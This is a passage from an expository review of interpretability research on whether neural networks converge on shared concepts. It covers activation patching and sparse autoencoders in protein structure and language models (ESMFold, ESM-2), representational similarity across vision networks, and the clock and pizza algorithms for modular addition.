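The tests so far cover only the programs' predictions. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, instead altered activations inside three networks: OpenFold, Boltz-1 and ESMFold, which replaces the alignment with activations from a model trained only on sequences. They used activation patching, copying activations from a network's run on one protein into its run on another. One protein had a hairpin and the other had two helices, and they patched in both directions. When they replaced the activations for a region in all 48 blocks, the predicted shape changed to match the source protein in about 4,000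 of 10,000 attempts.

They then repeated the successful cases, copying activations in only one block at a time. Copying the activations of single residues worked mainly in the first eight blocks. Copying the pair representation worked only from about block 25 onward, and best near block 35 in OpenFold and ESMFold. All three networks showed this pattern. Early blocks evidently move information about individual residues into the pair representation, which then determines the shape.

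Charge is part of that information. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates positive residues from negative ones. In proteins with two neighbouring helices, they shifted the activations for one helix towards positive and those for the other towards negative, imitating the opposite charges that often hold natural hairpins together. Doing this in the early blocks made all three networks predict hairpins in some cases. When they shifted both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge in ESMFold, the strands moved about 10 Å apart.

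These networks use charge in a way a chemist would recognise, even though similar programs leave molecules in pockets that should repel them. Both findings can be true because a network can respond to charge and still give more weight to a familiar binding position, and because the hairpin experiments changed the activations artificially, by three standard deviations.

In the later blocks, a linear probe can predict the distance between two residues from the pair representation with an $r^2$ of about 0.9. This result is less impressive because AlphaFold-type networks are also trained to predict these distances directly from the pair representation. No training target involves charge, so the result for charge is better evidence of something the networks learned without direct supervision.

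Lu and colleagues also tested whether the networks organise this information in the same way. They fitted a linear map from one network's pair representation to another's, then used it to copy activations between networks. Copying activations from one protein to another within ESMFold produced a hairpin in up to 22 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent when the activations came from OpenFold and 10 per cent when they came from Boltz-1. Nobody appears to have shown that another network could use AlphaZero's activations.

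All three networks, though, have a pair representation and triangle updates, and all learned to predict structures from the same public archive. ESMFold also builds on OpenFold's code, and OpenFold's activations map onto ESMFold's more accurately than Boltz-1's do ($r^2$ of about 0.9 against 0.75), as one would expect if a shared design contributes to the similarity. The experiment shows that networks with this general design converge, but it can't show that folding itself requires the two stages.

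Sparse autoencoders reduce the need to choose concepts in advance when studying ESMFold. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, trained them at five depths of its trunk and had a language model label 8,567 features. In the pair representation, 91 per cent of the labels described geometry, such as contacts, strand pairing or the regular spacing of a helix. In the activations for single residues, 57 per cent described geometry, and most of the rest described the kind of residue or its function.

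Liu and colleagues checked some of these labels against the predicted structures. Features labelled as sheets detected paired strands better than helix contacts, and features labelled as helices detected helix contacts better than paired strands. ESMFold therefore seems to separate helices from sheets much as biologists do, although it was trained to predict coordinates, not these categories. But helices and sheets differ so much in their geometry that it may be hard for a network to avoid separating them.

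The researchers also traced how features influence one another from block to block, and judged that about 73 per cent of the links agree with known biochemistry. For example, they accepted a link from a feature for leucine, an oily residue that tends to sit inside a protein, to a feature for contacts between distant parts of the chain. They rejected a link from a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for bonds that only cysteine can form. The 73 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many random pairs of features would also seem plausible, since a biochemist can find a reason for many combinations.

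### Taking the geometry out again

AlphaFold 3 (2024) removed some of what AlphaFold 2's designers had built in. It keeps the triangle updates but replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise. The diffusion model works on plain coordinates and has no built-in rotational symmetry. Instead, training rotates each structure at random, so the network has to learn that orientation doesn't matter. AlphaFold 3's accuracy in placing small molecules shows that a network can predict structures well without built-in rotational symmetry.

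Apple's *SimpleFold* (2025) goes further, using general-purpose transformer blocks without a pair representation or triangle updates. Its developers call the accuracy of the largest, 3-billion-parameter version "competitive" on standard tests, and argue that a large enough network can learn the symmetries of proteins from data. Triangle updates are therefore useful but not essential. Similarly, larger chess transformers can make up for a poor encoding of the board.

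Neither model is a controlled experiment, because the designers changed other things at the same time. AlphaFold 3 handles more kinds of molecules than AlphaFold 2 and trained on different data. SimpleFold is much larger than AlphaFold 2, which has about 93 million parameters, and it trained on millions of structures that earlier programs had predicted. Those predictions could have reintroduced some of the geometry that SimpleFold's designers left out, just as Stockfish's evaluations could have passed human chess concepts to DeepMind's transformer.

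Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that SimpleFold has the same concepts as AlphaFold 2. It might represent distances between residues in some other form, or produce good coordinates without them. Lu and colleagues say it is an open question whether networks without a pair representation go through the same two stages. Researchers could begin by trying to predict the distance between two residues from their activations in SimpleFold. They could then push the charges of neighbouring helices in opposite directions to see whether hairpins form.

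## Protein language models and the concepts of biologists

AlphaFold learned from measured structures, which already contain helices, sheets and contacts. Protein language models learn from amino-acid sequences without structures or labels, yet researchers have found representations of contacts, binding sites and protein families in them. They are therefore a closer parallel to AlphaZero, which learned through self-play.

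### Filling in hidden amino acids

A protein sequence is a string of letters, one for each amino acid. During training, a program hides some letters at random, and the network gives a probability for each of the twenty amino acids at every hidden position. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus M})$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x_i$ is the true amino acid at position $i$, and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus M}$ is the sequence of amino acids still visible. A hidden position adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives the true amino acid a probability of 50 per cent, and 3.0 if it gives all twenty amino acids equal probability.

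The parallel with self-play is loose. AlphaZero generates its own games and learns from their results, whereas a protein model learns only to predict missing amino acids in a fixed archive of natural sequences. This is closer to learning chess by filling in missing moves from recorded games. But the protein sequences contain no human concepts for the model to pick up, because they were produced by evolution rather than by people.

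Residues that touch tend to change together during evolution, so the letters carry information about a protein's shape. Residues 20 and 95, the pair from the previous section, must have opposite charges. In half of the related proteins, residue 20 is lysine (positive) and residue 95 is glutamate (negative), and in the other half the two are swapped. When residue 20 is hidden, a network that doesn't use residue 95 can't do better than 50 per cent, for a loss of 0.69. A network that uses residue 95 can predict residue 20 with certainty, for a loss of 0. Training therefore pushes the network to link the two positions, although the data doesn't label them as touching.

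### Contacts in attention maps

Attention lets a transformer make this link in one step. *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) tested whether attention maps show which residues touch. The best model in the paper, ESM-1b, has 650 million parameters and 660 attention heads. Each head produces a map with a number for every pair of residues.

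Some residues get high numbers with almost every other residue, so Rao and colleagues subtracted this background. If $m_{ij}$ is the number for residues $i$ and $j$, the corrected number is

$$m_{ij} - \frac{\big(\sum_{k} m_{ik}\big)\big(\sum_{k} m_{kj}\big)}{\sum_{k,l} m_{kl}}$$

For example, if a pair has a value of 6 in a map that totals 600, and its row adds up to 30 and its column to 40, its expected value is 30 × 40 / 600 = 2. Subtracting this from 6 gives a corrected value of 4. The team then predicted contacts from a weighted sum of the corrected maps. They fitted the weights on only 20 proteins with known structures, using a penalty that left 102 heads in use.

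They tested the method on 14,842 other proteins. For a protein of $L$ residues, they took the $L$ most confident predictions for pairs of residues at least 24 places apart and counted how many were real contacts. They compared the results with those of Gremlin, a program that fits a separate statistical model to the alignment of each protein's relatives.

| Method | Correct contacts |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, with the sequences ESM-1b trained on | 31.3% |
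| Gremlin, with larger, optimised alignments | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, single best head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, average of the ten best heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, weights fitted to Gremlin's predictions instead of structures | 39.9% |
| ESM-1b, weights fitted on 20 structures | 41.1% |

The contacts must already have been in the maps. The fitted weights are a kind of probe, but they are unlikely to have supplied the concept, because those in the fifth row were fitted without any measured structure. The single best head also comes close to Gremlin with the same sequences.

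Some networks of this kind learn contacts poorly. An earlier model in the series scored 13 per cent with 6 layers, 24 per cent with 12 and 35 per cent with 34. Contact predictions also improved steadily as a model got better at filling in letters. Both results fit the claim that the task favours the concept but a network needs enough capacity to learn it.

Most of ESM-1b's false contacts lie within a few positions of a real one. In one protein, the false contacts turned out to be contacts between two copies of the protein that bind together. Those residues constrain each other's evolution even though they aren't neighbours within a single folded chain, so the model's concept seems closer to dependence between residues than to physical proximity.

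The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that in some heads up to 63 per cent of the strong attention connects residues close together in space, against 1.3 per cent by chance, but notes that such figures are only correlations. An attention map alone therefore doesn't show that the model uses these contacts.

### Matching features to a database

Researchers went looking for the concept of contacts. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for other concepts in the smallest version of ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b. This version has 8 million parameters and six layers, each with 320 activations per residue. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the activations from 10,240 features.

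They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts label parts of proteins, such as binding sites, structural patterns and domains (sections with a characteristic fold or function). The score was F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, the two measures that Lin and colleagues applied to BT4's features:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Simon and Zou adjusted recall to count the share of domains in which a feature is active at least once, rather than the share of labelled residues it covers. One feature, for example, is active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. It never fires anywhere else, so its precision is 1, but it covers only 1.1 per cent of the labelled residues. Its F1 would be about 0.02 if recall were counted by residue, but counting by domain gives it a recall and F1 of 1.

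A feature matched a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

| | Single activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matches in the best layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Different concepts matched | up to 15 | up to 143 |

The contrast between 46 and 2,548 is smaller when they are expressed as shares, 14 and 25 per cent, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. The larger number of features doesn't explain the matches, however. In a control similar to AlphaZero's untrained network, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's parameters and trained new autoencoders on the result. No feature then matched a biological concept, although hundreds still responded to a particular amino acid.

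Under the adjusted recall, the recombinase feature counts as a match because it reliably marks the domain, even though it doesn't represent where the domain begins and ends. Other features divide a biologist's category into finer ones. Three features respond to slightly different parts of the binding site in kinases, a large family of enzymes. Another feature detects the barrel-shaped part of a particular family of receptors almost perfectly (F1 of 0.998), while two related features respond to such barrels more generally. The chess transformer BT4 likewise seems to split mate threats into special cases.

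In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2. They found that the model represents a protein with a mixture of generic features and features specific to one protein family. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the method to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which ESMFold builds on.

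Simon and Zou also tested whether ESM-2 uses some of its features. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three features respond to this pattern. Increasing the activation of one of them on a single glycine made the network more likely to predict another glycine three places later, where the researchers had changed nothing. Features for glycine in general affected only the position that the researchers altered. This is good causal evidence that ESM-2 uses features for a simple pattern. Simon and Zou chose that pattern because its effect is easy to measure, so the test provides little evidence about more complex concepts such as binding sites.

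### The features without a label

Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20 per cent of the features, and in each layer at least 290 of the 433 concepts had no matching feature. The network may be too small to represent the missing concepts. The unlabelled features are harder to interpret, because they could be new biology, known biology that Swiss-Prot doesn't cover, or artefacts of the autoencoder.

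Some features without a good Swiss-Prot match can certainly be described in ordinary terms. For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave a language model examples of proteins that activate the feature, together with information from Swiss-Prot, and asked it to describe the feature. From the descriptions, the language model could predict how strongly other proteins activate a feature, with a median correlation of 0.72. Features without a good Swiss-Prot match were about as easy to describe as the others. One of them responds to a type of helix, built from strands, that Swiss-Prot does not label.

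The database is also far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a specialised database of short functional motifs contained only about 350 in 2025, because finding them experimentally is so laborious. A feature can therefore lack a label because nobody has catalogued the pattern.

The features have led to a few corrections. One marks a pattern called the Nudix box and was strongly active in a protein that Swiss-Prot had not labeled as having one. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein does. A feature for a family of protein-cutting enzymes revealed a similar gap in Swiss-Prot. Biologists already knew both concepts. A third feature suggests where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but Simon and Zou say this needs further validation. No experiment has confirmed a new concept in any of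 these examples.

Adams and colleagues also treat features as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms when those features help to predict a property, such as heat stability, but have no known function. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features for known stabilising factors in small antibody fragments, along with residues that nobody had linked to stability. Experts still had to interpret the features by hand.

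A feature's label can also fail on new data. One feature of Evo 2, a language model for DNA, seemed to mark viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting such DNA, tested the feature on other genomes. The feature marked the viral regions cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others.

### Motif statistics instead of folding physics

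Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, asked how ESM-2 predicts contacts between residues. The model might have learned the physics of folding, or it might store statistics, either a separate set for each protein family or smaller sets for pairs of short fragments that many families share.

Physics is the least likely of these. ESM-2 does much better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, whereas the laws of physics apply equally to rare and common proteins. Zhang and colleagues also tested ESMFold on isoforms, variants that a cell can make from the same gene by leaving out a section. One isoform of myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two helices. ESMFold predicted that the remaining chain keeps almost exactly the shape it has in the complete protein, to within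 0.81 Å. That shape would expose oily residues that the missing helices normally cover from water, so the real chain probably doesn't hold it. The predictions for most of the 18 isoforms had the same problem.

AlphaFold 2 makes this mistake too, which fits the view that its energy function is reliable only near familiar structures. However, nobody has measured the shapes these isoforms take, so the error is inferred from chemistry.

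The team then measured directly how ESM-2 links residues. They changed each residue $i$ to each amino acid $a$ and recorded how much the network's score for every amino acid $b$ at every position $j$ changed:

$$J_{ia,jb} = f_{jb}(\mathbf{x}_{i \to a}) - f_{jb}(\mathbf{x})$$

In the earlier example, changing residue 20 from lysine to glutamate should raise the score for lysine at residue 95. A large change in the score identifies the pair as a likely contact. The method requires no attention maps or fitted weights. It also gives stronger evidence than an attention map that the network uses contacts, because it shows that the network's output depends on the link between the two residues.

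Across 1,431 proteins, 80 per cent of the distant contacts that this method predicted most confidently were real, compared with 67 per cent for a simple statistical model of each protein's alignment. The links also became more similar to those in the statistical model in larger versions of ESM-2, until the similarity levelled off at about 150 million parameters. ESM-2 seems to have stored much of what biologists used to calculate from alignments.

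Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a protein's sequence ESM-2 needs to predict a contact. They hid everything except two short segments that touch in the folded protein, then revealed the residues next to the segments a few at a time. ESM-2 recovered half of the contacts between nearby segments with about 16 extra residues on each side. Revealing neighbours was roughly three times as effective as revealing residues at random. In a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices almost 200 residues apart when it had 13 extra residues on each side, but predicted the complete contact with 14.

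Such jumps suggest that the network recognises a pair of fragments and retrieves the contact that usually goes with them. Zhang and colleagues concede that the visible fragments might sometimes be enough to identify the whole protein, so they can't rule out that the network stores whole folds. They also estimate that storing contact statistics for all known protein families would take about 4 billion parameters, close to the size beyond which ESM-2 improves little. This agreement is suggestive at best, because the estimate depends on rough guesses about the number of families and contacts.

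These results change what it means for ESM-2 to "rediscover" the concept of a contact. Biologists define a contact by where the atoms of two residues are, whereas ESM-2 links residues that usually vary together in similar sequences. The two concepts agree on almost all natural proteins but differ on a shortened myoglobin, much as KataGo's apparent count of liberties is wrong only on rings. Evolution has removed most proteins that don't fold, so the training data contain few cases where the two concepts differ.

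Many of the Swiss-Prot concepts are less affected, because they are partly statistical. Biologists find motifs by aligning related sequences and looking for what stays the same, and masked prediction rewards a network for learning the same patterns. When ESM-2 has a feature for the Nudix box, the network and the biologists have probably found the same regularity in the same kind of data. This convergence is real and needed no labels, but it comes more from the record of evolution than from the physics of proteins. A protein's family is close to a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, because either half of a sequence is often enough to identify it. However, the family does not fully mediate between the halves, because residues that touch across them still help to predict each other even when the family is known.

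ESM-2 may lack other concepts that biologists apply to the same data. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that protein language models capture which amino acids are likely in a given context, but don't infer how the sequences are related by descent.

### The same task with convolution

ESM-1b and ESM-2 are both transformers. In *Convolutions are competitive with transformers for protein sequence pretraining*, Yang, Fusi and Lu (2023) trained a convolutional network, CARP, to fill in hidden amino acids. CARP had 640 million parameters and was trained on 42 million sequences. Its loss on new proteins was 2.02, compared with 1.96 for ESM-1b. These losses are equivalent to choosing among 7.5 and 7.1 equally likely amino acids, respectively.

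The team then froze CARP and trained other networks to predict protein properties from its activations. As a control, they did the same with an untrained copy of CARP, whose parameters were random.

| Test | CARP | ESM-1b | Untrained CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant contacts, proteins from the 2018 structure contest | 23.7% | 28.2% | 9.7% |
| Distant contacts, proteins from a second benchmark | 42.0% | 44.4% | 12.6% |
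| Helix, strand or neither | 83% | 81% | 65% |
| Recognising the fold of a distant relative | 24% | 22% | 9% |

CARP also predicted the effects of mutations about as well as ESM-1b. Across 41 experiments, its average correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.46 for ESM-1b. Neither design has a clear overall advantage. ESM-1b, the transformer, does better on distant contacts, where one would expect attention to help, and slightly worse on helices and strands, which depend more on nearby residues. However, the contact scores have no error bars, and the two networks were trained on different versions of the sequence database.

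This comparison is better evidence about architecture than most in chess, because both networks learned the same task from nearly the same data without human labels. Both evidently contain a lot of information about protein structure. But the contact predictor that Yang and colleagues placed on top of CARP has 24 layers and learned from thousands of structures, so it can compute much of what a linear probe would need the network to have computed already. The untrained control shows that pretraining helps, but it doesn't show that CARP represents contacts in the same form as ESM-1b. Zhang's method of changing one residue at a time needs only a network's inputs and outputs, so it would work equally well on both designs and could compare the links they make between residues, pair by pair.

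### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take chemical formulas written as text, others take the positions of atoms, and three are general language models. The main measure is roughly whether two models represent the same inputs as most similar. It comes from work on the Platonic representation hypothesis and doesn't require a list of concepts.

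For small molecules, text-based models agreed moderately with models of atomic positions, and more than language models agree with vision models about captions and pictures. Protein sequence models and protein structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best of these pairs. Edamadaka and colleagues connect this with evidence that sequence models learn about folding. A simpler explanation is that proteins in the same family have similar sequences and similar structures, so a model that only recognised families would group proteins much as a structure model does. The study also counts two networks, ESM3 and ProstT5, as both sequence and structure models, which may raise the measured agreement.

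For materials, models that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the best model, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. But the best model and many of the other good ones had trained on the dataset used for this test, and shared data could make them both accurate and alike. This is a serious possibility because the study also found that, on familiar materials, networks with different designs but the same training data were more alike than networks with the same design but different data.

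When the researchers gave the materials models unfamiliar inputs, in this case large organic molecules, the representations grouped by architecture instead. Nearly all the models did badly, yet overall they represented almost the same incomplete information. Networks can therefore agree because they all miss the same things, so agreement alone doesn't show that they have found the structure of the problem. If chess networks behave similarly, comparing them only on ordinary positions would underestimate the influence of architecture.

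Some models didn't converge even where they performed well. MACE-OFF, which learned from small organic molecules, predicted their energies accurately but represented them quite differently from the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it is stuck in a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and they note that the model most others resemble does much better on a more varied test. Under Bosch and colleagues' Umwelt hypothesis, the same result would be adaptation to a smaller world. Training MACE-OFF's architecture on the broader data would help to decide between these explanations. If its representations then moved towards those of the other models, the architecture would not be what kept them apart.

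In another comparison, a change in training seems to have had much the same effect as a change in architecture. Some models of atomic positions have rotational symmetry built in. One version of the Orb V3 model doesn't, but it was trained with a penalty that encourages it to treat rotated structures consistently. Its representations closely resemble those of the models with built-in symmetry, while those of a version trained without the penalty resemble them much less. The two versions also differ in how they compute forces, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

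## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the task

The chess, Go and protein networks in most comparisons differ in more than their architecture, so it is often unclear what causes a difference in their concepts. Image recognition offers better controls because researchers have trained many different architectures on the same photographs. Very small tasks, such as adding numbers on a clock face or predicting a planet's orbit, are also useful because people know the right answer and can check how a network reaches it.

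### Measuring similarity without a list of concepts

To compare two vision networks, researchers usually show both the same images and compare all the activations at once, without naming any concepts. A popular measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put each network's activations in a table, $R$ or $R'$, with one row per image and one column per activation, and subtract each column's average. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, give the formula as

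$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\lVert R'^\top R \rVert^2}{\lVert R^\top R \rVert \,\lVert R'^\top R' \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Here are three invented networks and four photographs:

| Photograph | A: animal or vehicle | A: small or large | B: animal or vehicle | C: first activation | C: second activation |
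|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bicycle | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bus | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

For A and B, the top of the fraction is 16 and the bottom is 5.66 × 4, so CKA is 0.71. B lacks one of A's two distinctions. For A and C, the top is again 16, but the bottom is 5.66 × 2.83 = 16, so CKA is 1. One of C's activations contrasts small animals with large vehicles, and the other contrasts large animals with small vehicles, so C has no activation for animals. C contains the same information as A but divides it differently, so a perfect CKA score doesn't show that two networks have the same concepts.

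Other measures pair each activation in one network with one in the other and average the correlations. For A and C, the best pairing gives 0.71, so these measures detect the difference. But *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that they can also make networks look more different than they are. Networks often store more features than they have activations, which is called superposition, and each activation then mixes several features. If one network gives each feature its own activation and another mixes $n$ features equally, the correlation drops to $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features.

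To see whether this happens in practice, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of tiny networks to store up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 activations. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random start, but they mixed their shared features differently. After sparse autoencoders separated the features, the matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 or 32 activations, so networks that share a set of features can still have a low matching score before separation. The score fell for the networks with 8 activations, perhaps because those two networks had stored different features.

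Similarity scores can also be too high. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gröger and colleagues that wide and deep networks get inflated scores, and that the similarity left after correction is mainly agreement about which inputs are close neighbours. Klabunde and colleagues use one measure of this local agreement. If two networks each list the ten images most similar to a picture of a kitten and five images appear on both lists, the lists contain 15 different images, so the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

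This correction matters for the Platonic representation hypothesis because Huh and colleagues relied on a neighbour-based measure, and two networks can match on which items are neighbours yet arrange distant categories quite differently. Mahner and colleagues also cite evidence that networks for different kinds of data, such as text and images, become similar only when the data share enough information. Both findings narrow the hypothesis but don't refute it.

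Networks with similar activations can still behave differently. Klabunde and colleagues tested an earlier claim that networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors, all end up much alike. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, four measures showed that more resistant networks had more similar activations, but their predictions agreed less. On two smaller datasets, three of the four measures showed no significant rise in similarity. The researchers traced the disagreement in predictions to the last layer, which turns activations into a label, and found that retraining this layer brought the predictions closer together.

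### What 162 vision networks have in common

Mahner and colleagues wanted to know which properties of images are represented in many different networks. They gave 162 networks 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories, and computed how similarly each network represented every pair of photographs. They then split each network's table of similarities into 50 "dimensions", using a non-negative factorisation much like the one McGrath and colleagues applied to AlphaZero. Every photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension. Animals might score high on one dimension, and red things on another.

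To measure a dimension's universality, they matched each network's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other network and averaged the agreement, with a correction for chance. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single network agreed only to about 0.84, which is the practical maximum, so the most universal dimensions reached nearly two-thirds of it.

People then looked at the photographs with the highest scores on 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped photographs by a kind of object or another shared idea, sometimes along with a similar appearance. The dimensions that the networks share are therefore mostly ones that people can understand. But the dimensions peculiar to one network contribute just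 as much to its overall pattern of similarities, so a large part of what these networks represent is not shared.

The method would give the invented networks A and C the same dimensions, because it starts from similarities between images, and these are the same in both networks apart from scale. A universal dimension for animals therefore shows that many networks group animals together, but not that they have a feature for animals.

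### Changing one thing at a time

To isolate the effect of architecture, Mahner and colleagues compared 64 networks that had all learned to classify the same ImageNet photographs: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, six networks of a third design, MLP-Mixer, and three hybrids. Average universality did not differ significantly between these types of network.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the reported p-value of 0.33 includes a correction for making several comparisons. Without the correction, the p-value is about 0.065, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in 15. The estimate is also consistent with architecture explaining anywhere from none to 29 per cent of the variation, so the comparison rules out a dominant effect but not a moderate one.

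The equal averages seem unlikely to come from a split in which convolutional networks share one set of dimensions and transformers share another. The full collection contains 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, so in a clean split each convolutional network would share its dimensions with more networks and score higher.

Changing the objective had a clearer effect. One group of 25 networks had the same convolutional architecture and training images, but each learned a different task, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. After the researchers left out two tasks that did not fit into any larger group, the type of task explained about 60 per cent of the differences in universality. Object and scene classification produced the largest number of universal dimensions, and tasks about flat image properties produced the fewest. In two other comparisons of objectives,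 the differences were not significant after correction, but those comparisons involved only ten and nine networks.

Training data mattered little as long as they were broad. Networks trained on the standard version of ImageNet were about as universal as matched networks trained on a much larger version. Seven transformers trained on different collections of web images with captions differed less than seven networks picked at random. But in a separate set of four networks, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects.

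Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Their results fit the more specific reading that architecture matters less than whether a network has to recognise many kinds of object. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet correlated with universality. This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that larger and better networks become more alike.

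Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) and Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared how well different networks match human similarity judgements and brain activity. According to Mahner and colleagues, these studies found that training data and objectives often matter more than architecture when other factors are held constant. Mahner's own study agrees, but it is not fully independent of the earlier work, because most of its 162 networks come from Conwell's collection.

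Mahner and colleagues also found that networks with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in a visual area of macaque brains (a correlation of 0.74) and at predicting which of three objects people would call the odd one out (0.76). Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the human choice 42 per cent of the time and the less universal half 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The correlations are strong, but even the more universal half is far from reproducing human judgement. Bosch and colleagues warn that very different networks can predict brain activity about equally well, especially if researchers fit a flexible mapping between network and brain.

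### People made the data

Bosch and colleagues' objection about human photographs and labels applies to these networks, and the 1,854 categories in the test are human categories too. A dimension for food may recur in many networks because food is a natural grouping of images, or because people photograph food in similar ways and label it as food. Networks that learn without labels still learn from the same kinds of photographs, so they avoid only part of this problem.

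Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are biased towards tasks people find useful and that their images show everyday objects. When other researchers trained nine networks further to match human judgements, universality rose in eight of them. This could mean that people and networks share a good representation of the visual world. It could equally mean that the pool of networks already has a human bias, so making a network more like people also makes it more like the pool.

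The rules are the only human choices in AlphaZero's self-play games. The vision results provide more controlled evidence about architecture than the chess results do, but they are therefore weaker evidence that the shared concepts come from the world rather than from people.

### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition, unlike vision, has an agreed correct method that a network should discover. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1 because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12, and found two algorithms.

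Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. Since the network stores coordinates rather than angles, it has to use rules such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

which multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other. Attention makes this kind of multiplication possible.

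The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15 degrees. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint, (−0.93, −0.25), lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on this line through the centre, so the network only needs to find which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint. For that it needs absolute values, which are the same for opposite directions and easy for ordinary layers to compute.

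The outputs reveal which algorithm a network uses. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The clock gives every correct answer a score of 1. The pizza gives the correct answer 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite and their midpoint is close to the centre. For exact opposites such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre and carries no information about the sum. Networks compensate by combining several circles with the numbers in different orders. A pizza network answered 33 per cent of the sums correctly when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91 per cent when they kept three.

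An architectural setting decides between the algorithms. Zhong and colleagues replaced a transformer's attention weights $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the network has normal attention, and at $\alpha = 0$ it treats both inputs the same way whatever they are. Above a certain value of $\alpha$, networks mostly learned the clock, and below it mostly the pizza. The switch came at a higher value in wider networks, probably because widening a network strengthens its ordinary layers more than its attention. All the networks in this comparison added perfectly, so nothing in their accuracy revealed the difference.

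These two algorithms do not account for all the networks. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. The others used lines, more complicated curves or arrangements that the researchers did not analyse in detail. The test for a clean circle was strict, but the figures suggest that even this simple task has many solutions.

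### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes that the clock and the pizza are really different. It argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify a number from 0 to 11 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, only 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 3. Because 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but a group of neurons may respond to numbers about four apart, which gives an approximate remainder. Several groups with different spacings together identify the answer.

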